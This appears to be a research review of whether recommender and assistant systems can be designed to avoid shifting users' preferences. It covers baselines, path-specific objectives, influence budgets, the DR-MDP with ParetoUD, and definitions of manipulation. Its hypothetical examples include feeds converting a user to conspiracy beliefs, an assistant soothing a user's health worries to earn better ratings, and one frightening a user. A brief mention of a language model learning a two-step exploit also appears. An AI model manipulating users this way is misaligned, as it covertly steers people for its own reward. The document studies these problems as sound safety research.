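People who give up a recommender follow friends, search for things and read what newspapers put on their front pages, rather than seeing a random feed. A random draw from a real catalogue also isn't neutral, since creators have presumably learned to make what the current recommender promotes.

A random feed can also do harm. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing posts harden users' views, and a random feed shows a strong-left user about ten right-wing posts out of 30. That raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.68. The deliberate tampering strategy shows eight right-wing posts and raises it to about 0.61, so it would seem to have reduced polarization when compared with the random feed at the end of the run. The backfire effect behind these numbers has little support, but the problem remains without it, because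 any effect of a random feed counts as safe under this baseline.

Researchers trying to prevent AI side effects ran into a similar problem earlier. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalizes an agent for differences between its world and a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, which the paper calls interference. Likewise, if a feed is judged by a user's initial preferences, its objective still rewards showing nightclubs after the user has a baby and loses interest in them.

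Using the world as it would have been without the agent as the baseline avoids interference but can lead to offsetting. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The natural-preference term has a milder version of this flaw, since it rewards a feed for serving tastes the user would have acquired but hasn't. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing isn't always a safe policy.

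Carroll, who led the 2022 paper, has since criticized both baselines. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that judging by initial preferences can lock people into them, and that judging by natural ones means giving up on helping anyone do better than they would have done alone. The choice of baseline is partly a moral question. If the aim is only to flag recommenders for closer review, a random feed seems a defensible baseline, provided that someone also checks how it affects users.

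### Real logs and simulated people

There seems to be no published case of a platform predicting preference shifts in this way and penalizing them in a recommender for real users. Several studies have tried parts of this approach.

The Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, comes closest to testing forecasts against real outcomes. The researchers couldn't query Netflix's recommender directly, so they trained a model to predict what it would show a user with a given history. They then compared the predictions with the results of experiments that boosted particular titles. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) built models of YouTube Music users from their sign-up sessions and later listening, and used them to compare ways of asking new users about their tastes before live testing. Both studies rely on real behaviour, but they forecast what people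 will be shown or will choose, not how their tastes will change.

According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), TikTok users' watch time clusters around a few kinds of video on any given day, but the top five kinds account for only about a fifth of it over six months because the favourites rotate. A baseline of initial preferences would flag much of this rotation as preference shift, and the histories alone can't show how much of it came from the users and how much from the algorithm. Random exposure would help to separate the two, and *KuaiRand* (2022), a public log from a video platform, includes randomly chosen videos. But a few random videos in someone's feed only show how that person reacts to unselected content. Estimating natural preference shifts would require showing people nothing but random videos for months, and few would stay.

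In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content, accounting for how recommendations change what users want. In a film recommendation test, their policies produced more clicks and less harmful consumption than the alternatives. However, the test used real data only for its starting point, and the researchers specified how tastes would change.

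Since 2024, many researchers have used language models as simulated users. In one of the largest of these studies, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues had a language model write a psychological profile of each of about 24,000 Amazon customers from their real purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender offered every simulated customer five products, the language model picked one in character, and the recommender retrained on the results. Every five rounds, the language model revised each profile to reflect the simulated customer's purchases, keeping the original profile as an anchor.

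Recommendations narrowed in nearly every case. On office products, the recommenders that score items individually also made different customers' lists more alike than the newer ones that generate recommendations as sequences of codes did. But Yang and colleagues measured what customers were offered, not how far their profiles moved. They also didn't include a random recommender, so there is no baseline for natural drift. They could measure both fairly easily with the same setup.

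The harder question is whether language models realistically simulate how shoppers' preferences change. According to the survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), some simulators model drifting interests by adjusting how quickly the simulated user's memory decays. This is a hand-written rule of the kind that Carroll and colleagues set out to replace. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also altered what the user liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checked its simulated users against real experiments on food recommendations, which is the right kind of check. It leaves lasting changes in preferences to future work, and notes that they matter most when a simulator helps to train recommenders that influence people over time.

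Some researchers already train recommenders that way, without a penalty. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a learned model of user engagement. In a simulated ten-turn session, this recommender earned more reward than two alternatives, but the learned model itself assigned that reward. Carroll and colleagues' second table shows how much such scores can differ from the true values. The 2026 paper attributes 48% of the learned model's errors to randomness or to context unavailable to the model, and it describes the model as a useful proxy and not an oracle.

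A recommender can also use forecasts of changing tastes to change them on purpose. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a language model plan a sequence of films meant to lead a viewer to a chosen target, such as *The Great Dictator*. Three volunteers compared its sequences with those of an earlier method and preferred the language model's 66.7%, 63.6% and 84.2% of the time. The volunteers were judging sequences planned for other people from their viewing histories, so the comparison doesn't show whether watching the films would make anyone want to see the last one.

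## Can the incentive to shift preferences be removed from the objective?

Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduces the reward a recommender gets from changing users' preferences, but with a long enough horizon, changing them can still increase its total reward. Another approach is to stop counting the clicks that the recommender gains by changing preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general version of this idea.

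"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers of a news feed can't write down which beliefs it should produce, and it might be unethical to try. A share price is another, since a trading system that deliberately moves it may be illegal. The rest of the environment is the *robust* state, where ordinary rewards work well enough. In the two-item feed, the user's taste for B is delicate, and the feed's records about the user are robust.

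Farquhar and colleagues' approach gives the feed no reward for changing the user's tastes, which are the delicate state here. It doesn't hold those tastes fixed, so the feed may still change them.

### Counting only some of an action's effects

The method borrows the idea of a path-specific effect from the study of causation. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure chemically and also makes patients feel well enough to exercise, which lowers it further. The effect along the chemical path is how much blood pressure would drop if patients took the drug but exercised only as much as they would have without it.

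For a feed, the path to block runs from a recommendation through the user's tastes to later clicks. The procedure is as follows.

1. The designers divide the state into delicate and robust parts.
2. They choose a default and forecast how the user's tastes would develop under it, starting from the user's tastes now. The forecast must not depend on the action that the system is considering, even indirectly.
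3. For each possible action, they simulate what would follow if the system took it and then kept to its expected policy. The robust state responds to the action as usual, but the tastes follow the forecast.
4. They add up the simulated rewards and train the system to choose the action with the highest total.
5. At the next decision, they make a new forecast from the user's actual tastes at that point.

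In the paper's notation, the system maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that it would have had after the default action $\bar a$.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast. The most principled is to simulate a recommender that the designers trust. If that is too hard, the designers can use a rule of thumb about how tastes usually develop, or assume that tastes stay as they are.

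In the two-item feed, a recommendation affects later clicks only through the user's taste for B, so the path-specific objective leads to the same recommendations as a myopic one. The two objectives differ when an action affects later clicks in some other way. Suppose the feed can also use one slot to ask which teams the user follows. The question gets no click and doesn't change the user's tastes, but the answer lets the feed pick better A items, which the user clicks on 60% of the time.

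| What the objective counts | Always A | Always B | Question, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next slot only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ten slots | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Ten slots, with the taste for B held at 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A myopic feed shows A, an ordinary long-horizon feed shows B, and a path-specific feed asks the question. The path-specific feed plans ahead, but it gets 1.5 fewer clicks than the 6.9 the platform could have had.

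The third step is the hard one in practice. No experiment can measure a path-specific effect of this kind, except over a single time step. The platform would have to know what someone would click on after seeing a recommendation if their tastes were what they would have been without it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the platform could work this out with a simulator, given extra assumptions. It would also need a way to observe the user's tastes.

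### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing in the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues then made the person's position the delicate state and held it fixed in the agent's simulations. In those simulations, the person blocked the short way whatever the agent did, so the agent took the long way.

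When Farquhar and colleagues made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the shorter route, which the person no longer blocked, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. For a feed, it means the system will make use of changes in someone's tastes, including those it caused by accident.

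The second experiment returns to the simulated news site of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, where an outer loop repeatedly copies the most accurate learners. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a site shouldn't try to alter what people want but may win them over with good service. They changed only the outer loop's score, which now measured each learner against the interests readers would have had under one of the three kinds of forecast.

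Over 100 runs, all three versions ended with less change in readers' interests than ordinary selection did. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. The mix of readers shifted about as much as before, as intended. Forecasting with a random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end, because it made the learners more accurate.

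This success is fairly narrow. The learners were already myopic apart from the outer loop, so the method removed an incentive that only selection had revealed. Readers' interests also kept drifting under every version.

### Myopia and frozen tastes

Keeping the learner myopic is simpler because it doesn't require making a forecast or dividing the state. Farquhar's later MONA experiment used a short horizon to stop a language model from learning a two-step exploit. Myopia fails if something outside the training loop rewards long-run results, as the outer loop did on the news site.

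Making a recommender myopic also reduces engagement. In the table above, the myopic feed never asks its useful question. Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender also got less engagement than their long-horizon one, though much of that gap came from shifting users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research on news and social media in which reinforcement learning significantly increased engagement compared with systems that don't plan ahead. A company would have to give up some of that gain without knowing how much of it came from shifting users' tastes.

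*Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes another remedy, rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. If the model estimates the user's taste for B at 0.3, the recommender gains nothing by raising the actual taste to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues show that this is a special case of their method, in which the forecast holds tastes fixed.

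The model has to predict what the *original* user would click on. If a platform trains it on ordinary logs and lets it account for how many B items a person has already seen, it will predict a click rate of 0.3 for the first B item and 0.9 for the seventh. A feed that maximizes predicted clicks over ten items will then score always-B at 6.9, which restores the incentive to shift preferences. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

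*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies goal-directed systems by changing a rule of the environment, letting the system adapt, and seeing whether its policy changes. The same method could help check whether a recommender still has an incentive to shift preferences. One could change how quickly simulated users' tastes respond to what they see, then retrain both the click model and the recommender. If the recommender's policy changes, its score probably still depends on influencing people.

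A frozen model also goes out of date. A recommender scored by a frozen model resembles the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds example that accepted a correction to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent *time-inconsistency-ignoring*.

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a recommender that uses a frozen model of the user's tastes as its reward function. They worry about a user who independently develops an interest in politics and clicks on political stories whenever they appear. The feed would still show few of them, because its model describes someone who didn't care about politics. In the two-item feed, suppose a friend gets the user hooked on B and their click rate on it jumps to 0.8. The frozen model still values B at 0.3, so the feed keeps showing A and loses at least 0.3 clicks per item on average.

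Updating the model solves this, but the update also includes any changes the feed itself has caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers need a way to tell natural changes from induced ones, and they think Carroll and colleagues have made only partial progress on it. The path-specific method has the same problem. It starts each decision from the user's actual tastes, which include new interests but also any accidental effects of the feed.

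### Drift without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes a system safe only if its unintended effects on that state are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state *stable*. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while being pulled in many directions.

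The user's tastes in the two-item feed aren't stable. If their taste for B starts at 0.6, a path-specific feed has no incentive to change it, but still shows B and raises that taste to 0.9, as a myopic feed does. On the simulated news site, even random recommendations changed readers' interests, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider a case where the content that most interests someone, given their current world-view, happens to radicalize them. An objective that ignores the effect on beliefs still favours that content. They leave this problem to future work and concede that stability seems hard to prove.

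*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable serves as a proxy for it. On the news site, learners could still gain by influencing who visits. If outrage brings people back, a feed that is rewarded for return visits has an incentive to provoke it, and the outrage may also change readers' interests.

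A path-specific objective that ignores every effect on users' tastes also removes the incentive to prevent harmful changes in those tastes. In the model by Chee and colleagues, the system never recommends harmful content, but its recommendations can change users' tastes and make them more likely to seek it out. Their recommender is designed to prevent this, but it would have no incentive to do so under that objective.

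There seems to be no published trial of a path-specific objective or a frozen taste model on a live recommender. Platforms do use systems that predict only the next response, which is a standard way to build a recommender, but nobody seems to have publicly tested whether this protects users' tastes.

### Limiting the amount of influence

A platform could instead put a limit on how much its recommender changes people, whatever the reason for the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, and that designers should therefore govern this influence. One of their proposals compares a user's preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with what they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

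$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between the two average preferences. The sum of $\Delta(t)$ over time must stay within a budget, and $\Delta(t)$ must not exceed a cap at any step. The baseline might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational software.

For example, suppose the baseline for the two-item feed is to always show A, and we measure the gap between the user's taste for B and what it would be under that baseline after each of ten items.

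| Plan | Clicks | Largest gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One B, then nine A | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Six A, then four B | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Four A, then six B | 5.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Always B | 6.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

With a budget of 1.0, no plan beats always showing A, because the feed has to show B six times before it gains anything, and that uses at least 2.1. If the budget were 2.1, the feed could show B only in the last six slots, gain an extra 0.3 of a click and end with the user's taste for B at its maximum. A late change uses little of the budget because it has little time to add up. A cap of 0.2 would prevent this, since it allows only two showings of B.

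Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the user is from the baseline at any moment. A speed limit would cap how far the user moves from one step to the next. In the two-item feed, a speed limit of 0.1 per step would let the feed move the user from 0.3 to 0.9.

The formula's use of averages is a more serious problem. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push a neutral user far to the left or equally far to the right. The average outcome is still neutral, so the measured gap is zero. A designer could avoid this by comparing the full distributions of outcomes instead of their averages.

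Unlike a path-specific objective, a budget also limits accidental drift. If B starts at 0.6, the cap of 0.2 lets the feed show B only twice. But the user now clicks on B 80% of the time and gets A instead, so the limit can deprive people of things they have come to enjoy. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch, with no experiments, and leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of both limits open.

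### Users who ignore recommendations

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study what people can do for themselves. In their model, opinions run from −1 to 1, and a recommendation affects someone directly only if they click on it. In one simulation, the opinion of a user who clicks becomes a weighted average of their original opinion (40%), the average opinion of the people around them (10%) and the recommended item (50%). If they skip the item, the weights are 80% for their original opinion and 20% for other people's.

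A passive user clicks with a fixed probability. A reactive user checks after each step whether their opinion has moved too far from where it began, and if so clicks less often from then on. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if always clicking would move a reactive user's opinion too far, their probability of clicking almost surely falls to zero.

Suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and all users except the one being considered click on everything. By the paper's formulas, the others settle at about 0.11. The remaining user ends up at about 0.02 if they are passive and click 90% of the time, and at about −0.78 if they are reactive. The reactive user still moves a little because their friends keep following the recommendations.

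The reactive user gives up all the enjoyment and information the feed could have provided. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh weigh those benefits against the change in opinion. If each click is worth 1 in the example above, reacting is the better long-run policy only for users who put less than about 47% of the weight on consuming content. The rule also never lets the user start clicking more again, a limitation the researchers leave for future work.

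It also assumes that people remember their original opinion and notice when they no longer hold it. Someone who has gradually come to love B may see nothing to correct. And if just seeing an item changes people, as in the two-item feed, refusing to click doesn't help.

Enough reactive users could weaken the platform's incentive. If users stopped clicking on B as soon as their taste for it passed 0.5, the feed would never recover its early losses. But in simulations, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh found that one reactive user among 100 barely changes the platform's average click rate. Their platforms repeated one item or periodically looked for a more popular one. They did not study a learner that plans ahead, which might find a way around its users' caution.

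They didn't test the policy on real people either, but they cite surveys in which users reported choosing strategically what to consume. Some people therefore already practise a version of the policy, though many may be trying to get better recommendations rather than protect their opinions.

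## Which changes in preferences should a system avoid causing?

A budget on influence counts every change in a user's tastes the same way, so it would restrict a feed that led someone to enjoy opera as much as one that led them to despise their neighbours. But school, friends and arguments change people's tastes all the time, and most people are glad of many of these changes. A designer who wants to prevent only harmful changes has to say which ones are harmful, and a user may judge the same change differently before and after it happens.

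### One event, two ratings

Carroll and colleagues build this disagreement into the decision model itself in their 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), written

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, as in the ordinary model.
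- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, $\theta$, covers anything in the person that affects how they rate events, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
- $T$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- $R_\theta$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

The ordinary model gives an event one reward, whereas here it has one for each cognitive state. An engineer could include the cognitive state in $S$ and keep a single reward function, but Carroll and colleagues point out that someone would still have to decide whose rating goes into that function. The obvious choice is the person's rating at that moment, but there are others.

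The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not at each step. Seeing them makes him a believer by the next step, and he stops believing after a step without them.

| What the feed does | Original Bob's rating | Converted Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Leaves him alone | +10 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also rates what happens to the other. The original Bob wouldn't want the feed to show him conspiracy theories even if he had become a believer. The totals over five steps, starting with the original Bob, are as follows.

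| Whose ratings count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −500 | +50 |
| Converted Bob | +500 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +300 | +50 |

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two selves want opposite things.

### Eight ways to choose whose rating counts

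Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it does to the original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him, over three steps or more | Permits unwanted influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end, rating everything that happened | Converts him, even over one step | Permits the most influence |
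| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks people in, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improvement, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Forbids all influence |
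| Myopic reward | The person now, rating only the next step | Leaves him alone | Permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Permits whatever that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly all influence |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning on clicks maximizes real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. In one example, converting a user named Bob gives a reward of −100 in the first step and 100 in every later step. Converting him earns less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30).

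The argument that the feed has done Bob a favour because he enjoys himself more as a believer assumes that ratings from different selves are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues test this assumption with an example in which a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but over five steps, leaving the person alone gives a total reward of 25, while influencing them for four steps and then stopping gives 85. Maximising real-time reward therefore leads to a policy that both selves object to. That may be defensible if the higher ratings mean greater happiness, but they might only mean that the person rates more generously after being influenced.

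Final reward ignores the user's earlier preferences and counts only the final ones. The rationale is that people judge best in hindsight, but this leaves the system free to shape the preferences it will be judged by. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers.

Optimizing for initial reward, for example with a frozen model of a user's tastes, seems safer, but it will keep Bob a believer if he already is one when the system first asks him. Updating the model regularly may not help, because a converted Bob will ask for the same thing again. Optimizing for initial reward can even push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves Derek's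 initial wishes urges him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, scoring −10 by his own current ratings at every step from then on.

Optimizing the natural shifts reward also leads to Derek becoming a poet, because he would have kept that ambition without the assistant. Carroll's earlier penalty belongs to this family, and one advantage of the family is that a platform can try to estimate the baseline. Optimizing the myopic reward leads to Derek becoming a poet too, but it also leads to serving clickbait to a reader who enjoys it today and will trust the feed less tomorrow.

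Constrained real-time reward amounts to an influence budget of zero. In all five of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system following it would do nothing or, in the clickbait case, show the ordinary news that counts as the default.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but the designer must already know which version that is. If the chosen version shares Derek's ambition, the system would still make him a poet.

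Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. The original Bob rates the system doing nothing above every other policy, so only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the objective's main drawback.

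The paper's own examples also suggest that ParetoUD is less safe than it sounds. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates this situation at −1. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and, because he always falls one short, drinks two. ParetoUD recommends frightening him because every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one. But the frightened Charlie rates his own situation at −5. ParetoUD compares the two outcomes using one set of ratings at a time, so the anxiety counts equally against both and doesn't affect the comparison.

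Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either errs toward causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They chose their examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples are not evidence of how often it would.

### Same numbers, different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wishes the trainer would nudge her whenever she is tired.

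Diana's ratings, and the way they change, are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only this information must treat the two cases alike. It will either let the feed change what Bob wants or stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, though some would call the nudges paternalistic.

A critic could say that the model leaves out what matters, since exercise is good for Diana and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that designers can't expect to list every morally relevant fact for a platform that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. The critic seems right at least about Bob. A designer willing to say that some beliefs are false can treat him differently from Diana, but the designer has to make that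 judgement, because it can't be derived from any formula for combining ratings.

### Manipulation with and without intent

People might also distinguish the two cases by how the change happens. The trainer nudges Diana openly, while Bob may not notice how his feed is changing him. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and won't use force, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan or make her feel guilty. These tactics are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and they are the usual examples of manipulation.

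*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly. The paper counts a behaviour as intentional if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) notes that requiring intent separates purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation.

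It is hard to test whether a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise account of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

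The same test applies to the two-item feed. Showing B all ten times gets 6.9 clicks, while showing A first and then B nine times gets 6.5. If showing A raised the user's taste for B by 0.1, as showing B does, the second plan would get 7.1 clicks and the feed would choose it. The feed therefore intends to raise the user's taste for B when it opens with B. A myopic feed with B starting at 0.6 doesn't intend this, because it would still choose B's 0.6 over A's 0.5 if A had the same effect.

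Ward and colleagues refine the definition for agents that act for several reasons. For example, a donor may want to help people, look generous and pay less tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. The donor intends all three outcomes, but doesn't intend to receive the newsletter that the charity sends to donors. Similarly, a feed might show an item both to get a click today and to influence later clicks.

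Intention also depends on the agent's own model of the world. The linear bandit that Lankireddy and colleagues studied can polarize people, but under this account of intention it can't intend to, because it assumes that users' tastes are fixed.

Intending to influence someone isn't enough for manipulation, since teachers intend to influence their pupils. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. The recommender therefore earns the same reward whether it matches the user's taste or always shows addictive content, because the user always watches. In both cases it intends the user to watch, but it gets them to do so in different ways.

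Other definitions focus on how a system changes preferences. One influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman object that a guilt trip manipulates people even when they can see what is happening. They consider covertness a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

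Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses people's reasoning would cover guilt trips, but it would also cover a radio station playing a song twice a day, since hearing a song often makes people like it more without giving them any reason to. Few would call that manipulation. A narrower definition, based on exploiting a weakness, would condemn a platform for showing advertisements to teenagers when they feel worthless, for example, whether or not anyone planned it. But designers would then need to define what counts as a weakness.

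The choice matters for the law because the EU's AI Act concerns "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could look to the designers' intentions or the product's purpose. It could also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Foreseeability suits recommenders better than intent, because most of the drift in the earlier simulations occurred without any intent to cause it. A foreseeability test would also make forecasts of preference shifts legally important, since a platform that had predicted a shift could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

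### Endorsement after the fact

Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health rather than remind her of them. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she endorses a result that would have horrified her at the start.

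There is a serious case for trusting the later Alice, because people often can't judge an experience before they have had it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform both what a person knows and who they are. A system that holds people to their current values may keep them from such experiences.

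Tomašev and colleagues also simulate the cost of holding people back. In their model, an assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, which pulls the user toward their own past, while the user tries to adapt to a changing society. If society drifts steadily at speed $v$, the user ends up trailing it by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\, v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from society. At the paper's default settings ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, $w$ 0.05, $v$ 0.002), the gap is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without an assistant. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes it 0.24.

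In the model, people do better the closer their values are to those that suit their society. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim. If Bob lived among conspiracy theorists, his conversion would be a successful adaptation in the model.

One objection to relying on endorsement is that the influence may have produced it. Bob approves of his conversion because he has been converted, so his approval is poor evidence that the feed did him any good. But if this circularity were enough to dismiss Bob's approval, it would also be enough to dismiss the gratitude of a graduate, who judges her education with a mind that education shaped.

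One reply is to also require the earlier self's agreement, as ParetoUD roughly does. But that would rule out making a reluctant child go to school.

Another approach, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is for people whose values change to choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. Applied to Bob's ratings with fixed weights, this favours converting him unless the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. With equal weights, converting him scores 0 over the five steps and leaving him alone scores −225. The result depends on the weights, and Bob's two selves would presumably disagree about those too.

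It may be more useful to ask whether someone still endorses a change after learning how it came about. Alice might be angry to learn that her assistant had soothed her worries because contented users give better ratings. The graduate would probably not mind a full account of her lessons. A platform could try this test by telling users what the feed had been promoting to them and offering to reset it. But the test would fail for a thorough convert, who might be grateful for the feed's influence even after learning about it.

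### What people want to want

A person can also have desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires, and his standard case is an addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) treats agreement between first- and second-order desires as one part of being authentic. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter. She wants to be a lawyer in some sense, since she goes to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

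On this view, a system should avoid strengthening desires that the user would rather not have. Unlike endorsement after the fact, this standard can condemn a change while the person is still acting on the new taste. (Economists have tried to measure such conflicts by experiment.)

Brown argues that feeds work against second-order desires by design, because they learn from clicks and watch time, which don't show whether people endorse what they are doing. He suggests surveying people about what they want, letting them choose between ranking systems, or building recommenders they can talk to. He acknowledges research finding that many users ignore existing controls, but thinks more ambitious tools might do better.

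But second-order desires can change too. Brown accepts that people partly construct them over a lifetime, often with help from others. The BBC journalist Ellie House, for example, realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian themes. Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding, and a feed limited to what House had asked for might never have led her to it.

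Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of conservative religious content. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back on contact with her relatives, but the feed was only responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on. An explanation would have corrected Farah's mistake, but it wouldn't settle which of her desires she ought to endorse.

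The DR-MDP handles people's desires about their own preferences poorly. Carroll and colleagues note that it can express these desires only indirectly, through ratings of the system's actions, and suggest letting people directly rate changes from one cognitive state to another.

### Adaptive preferences

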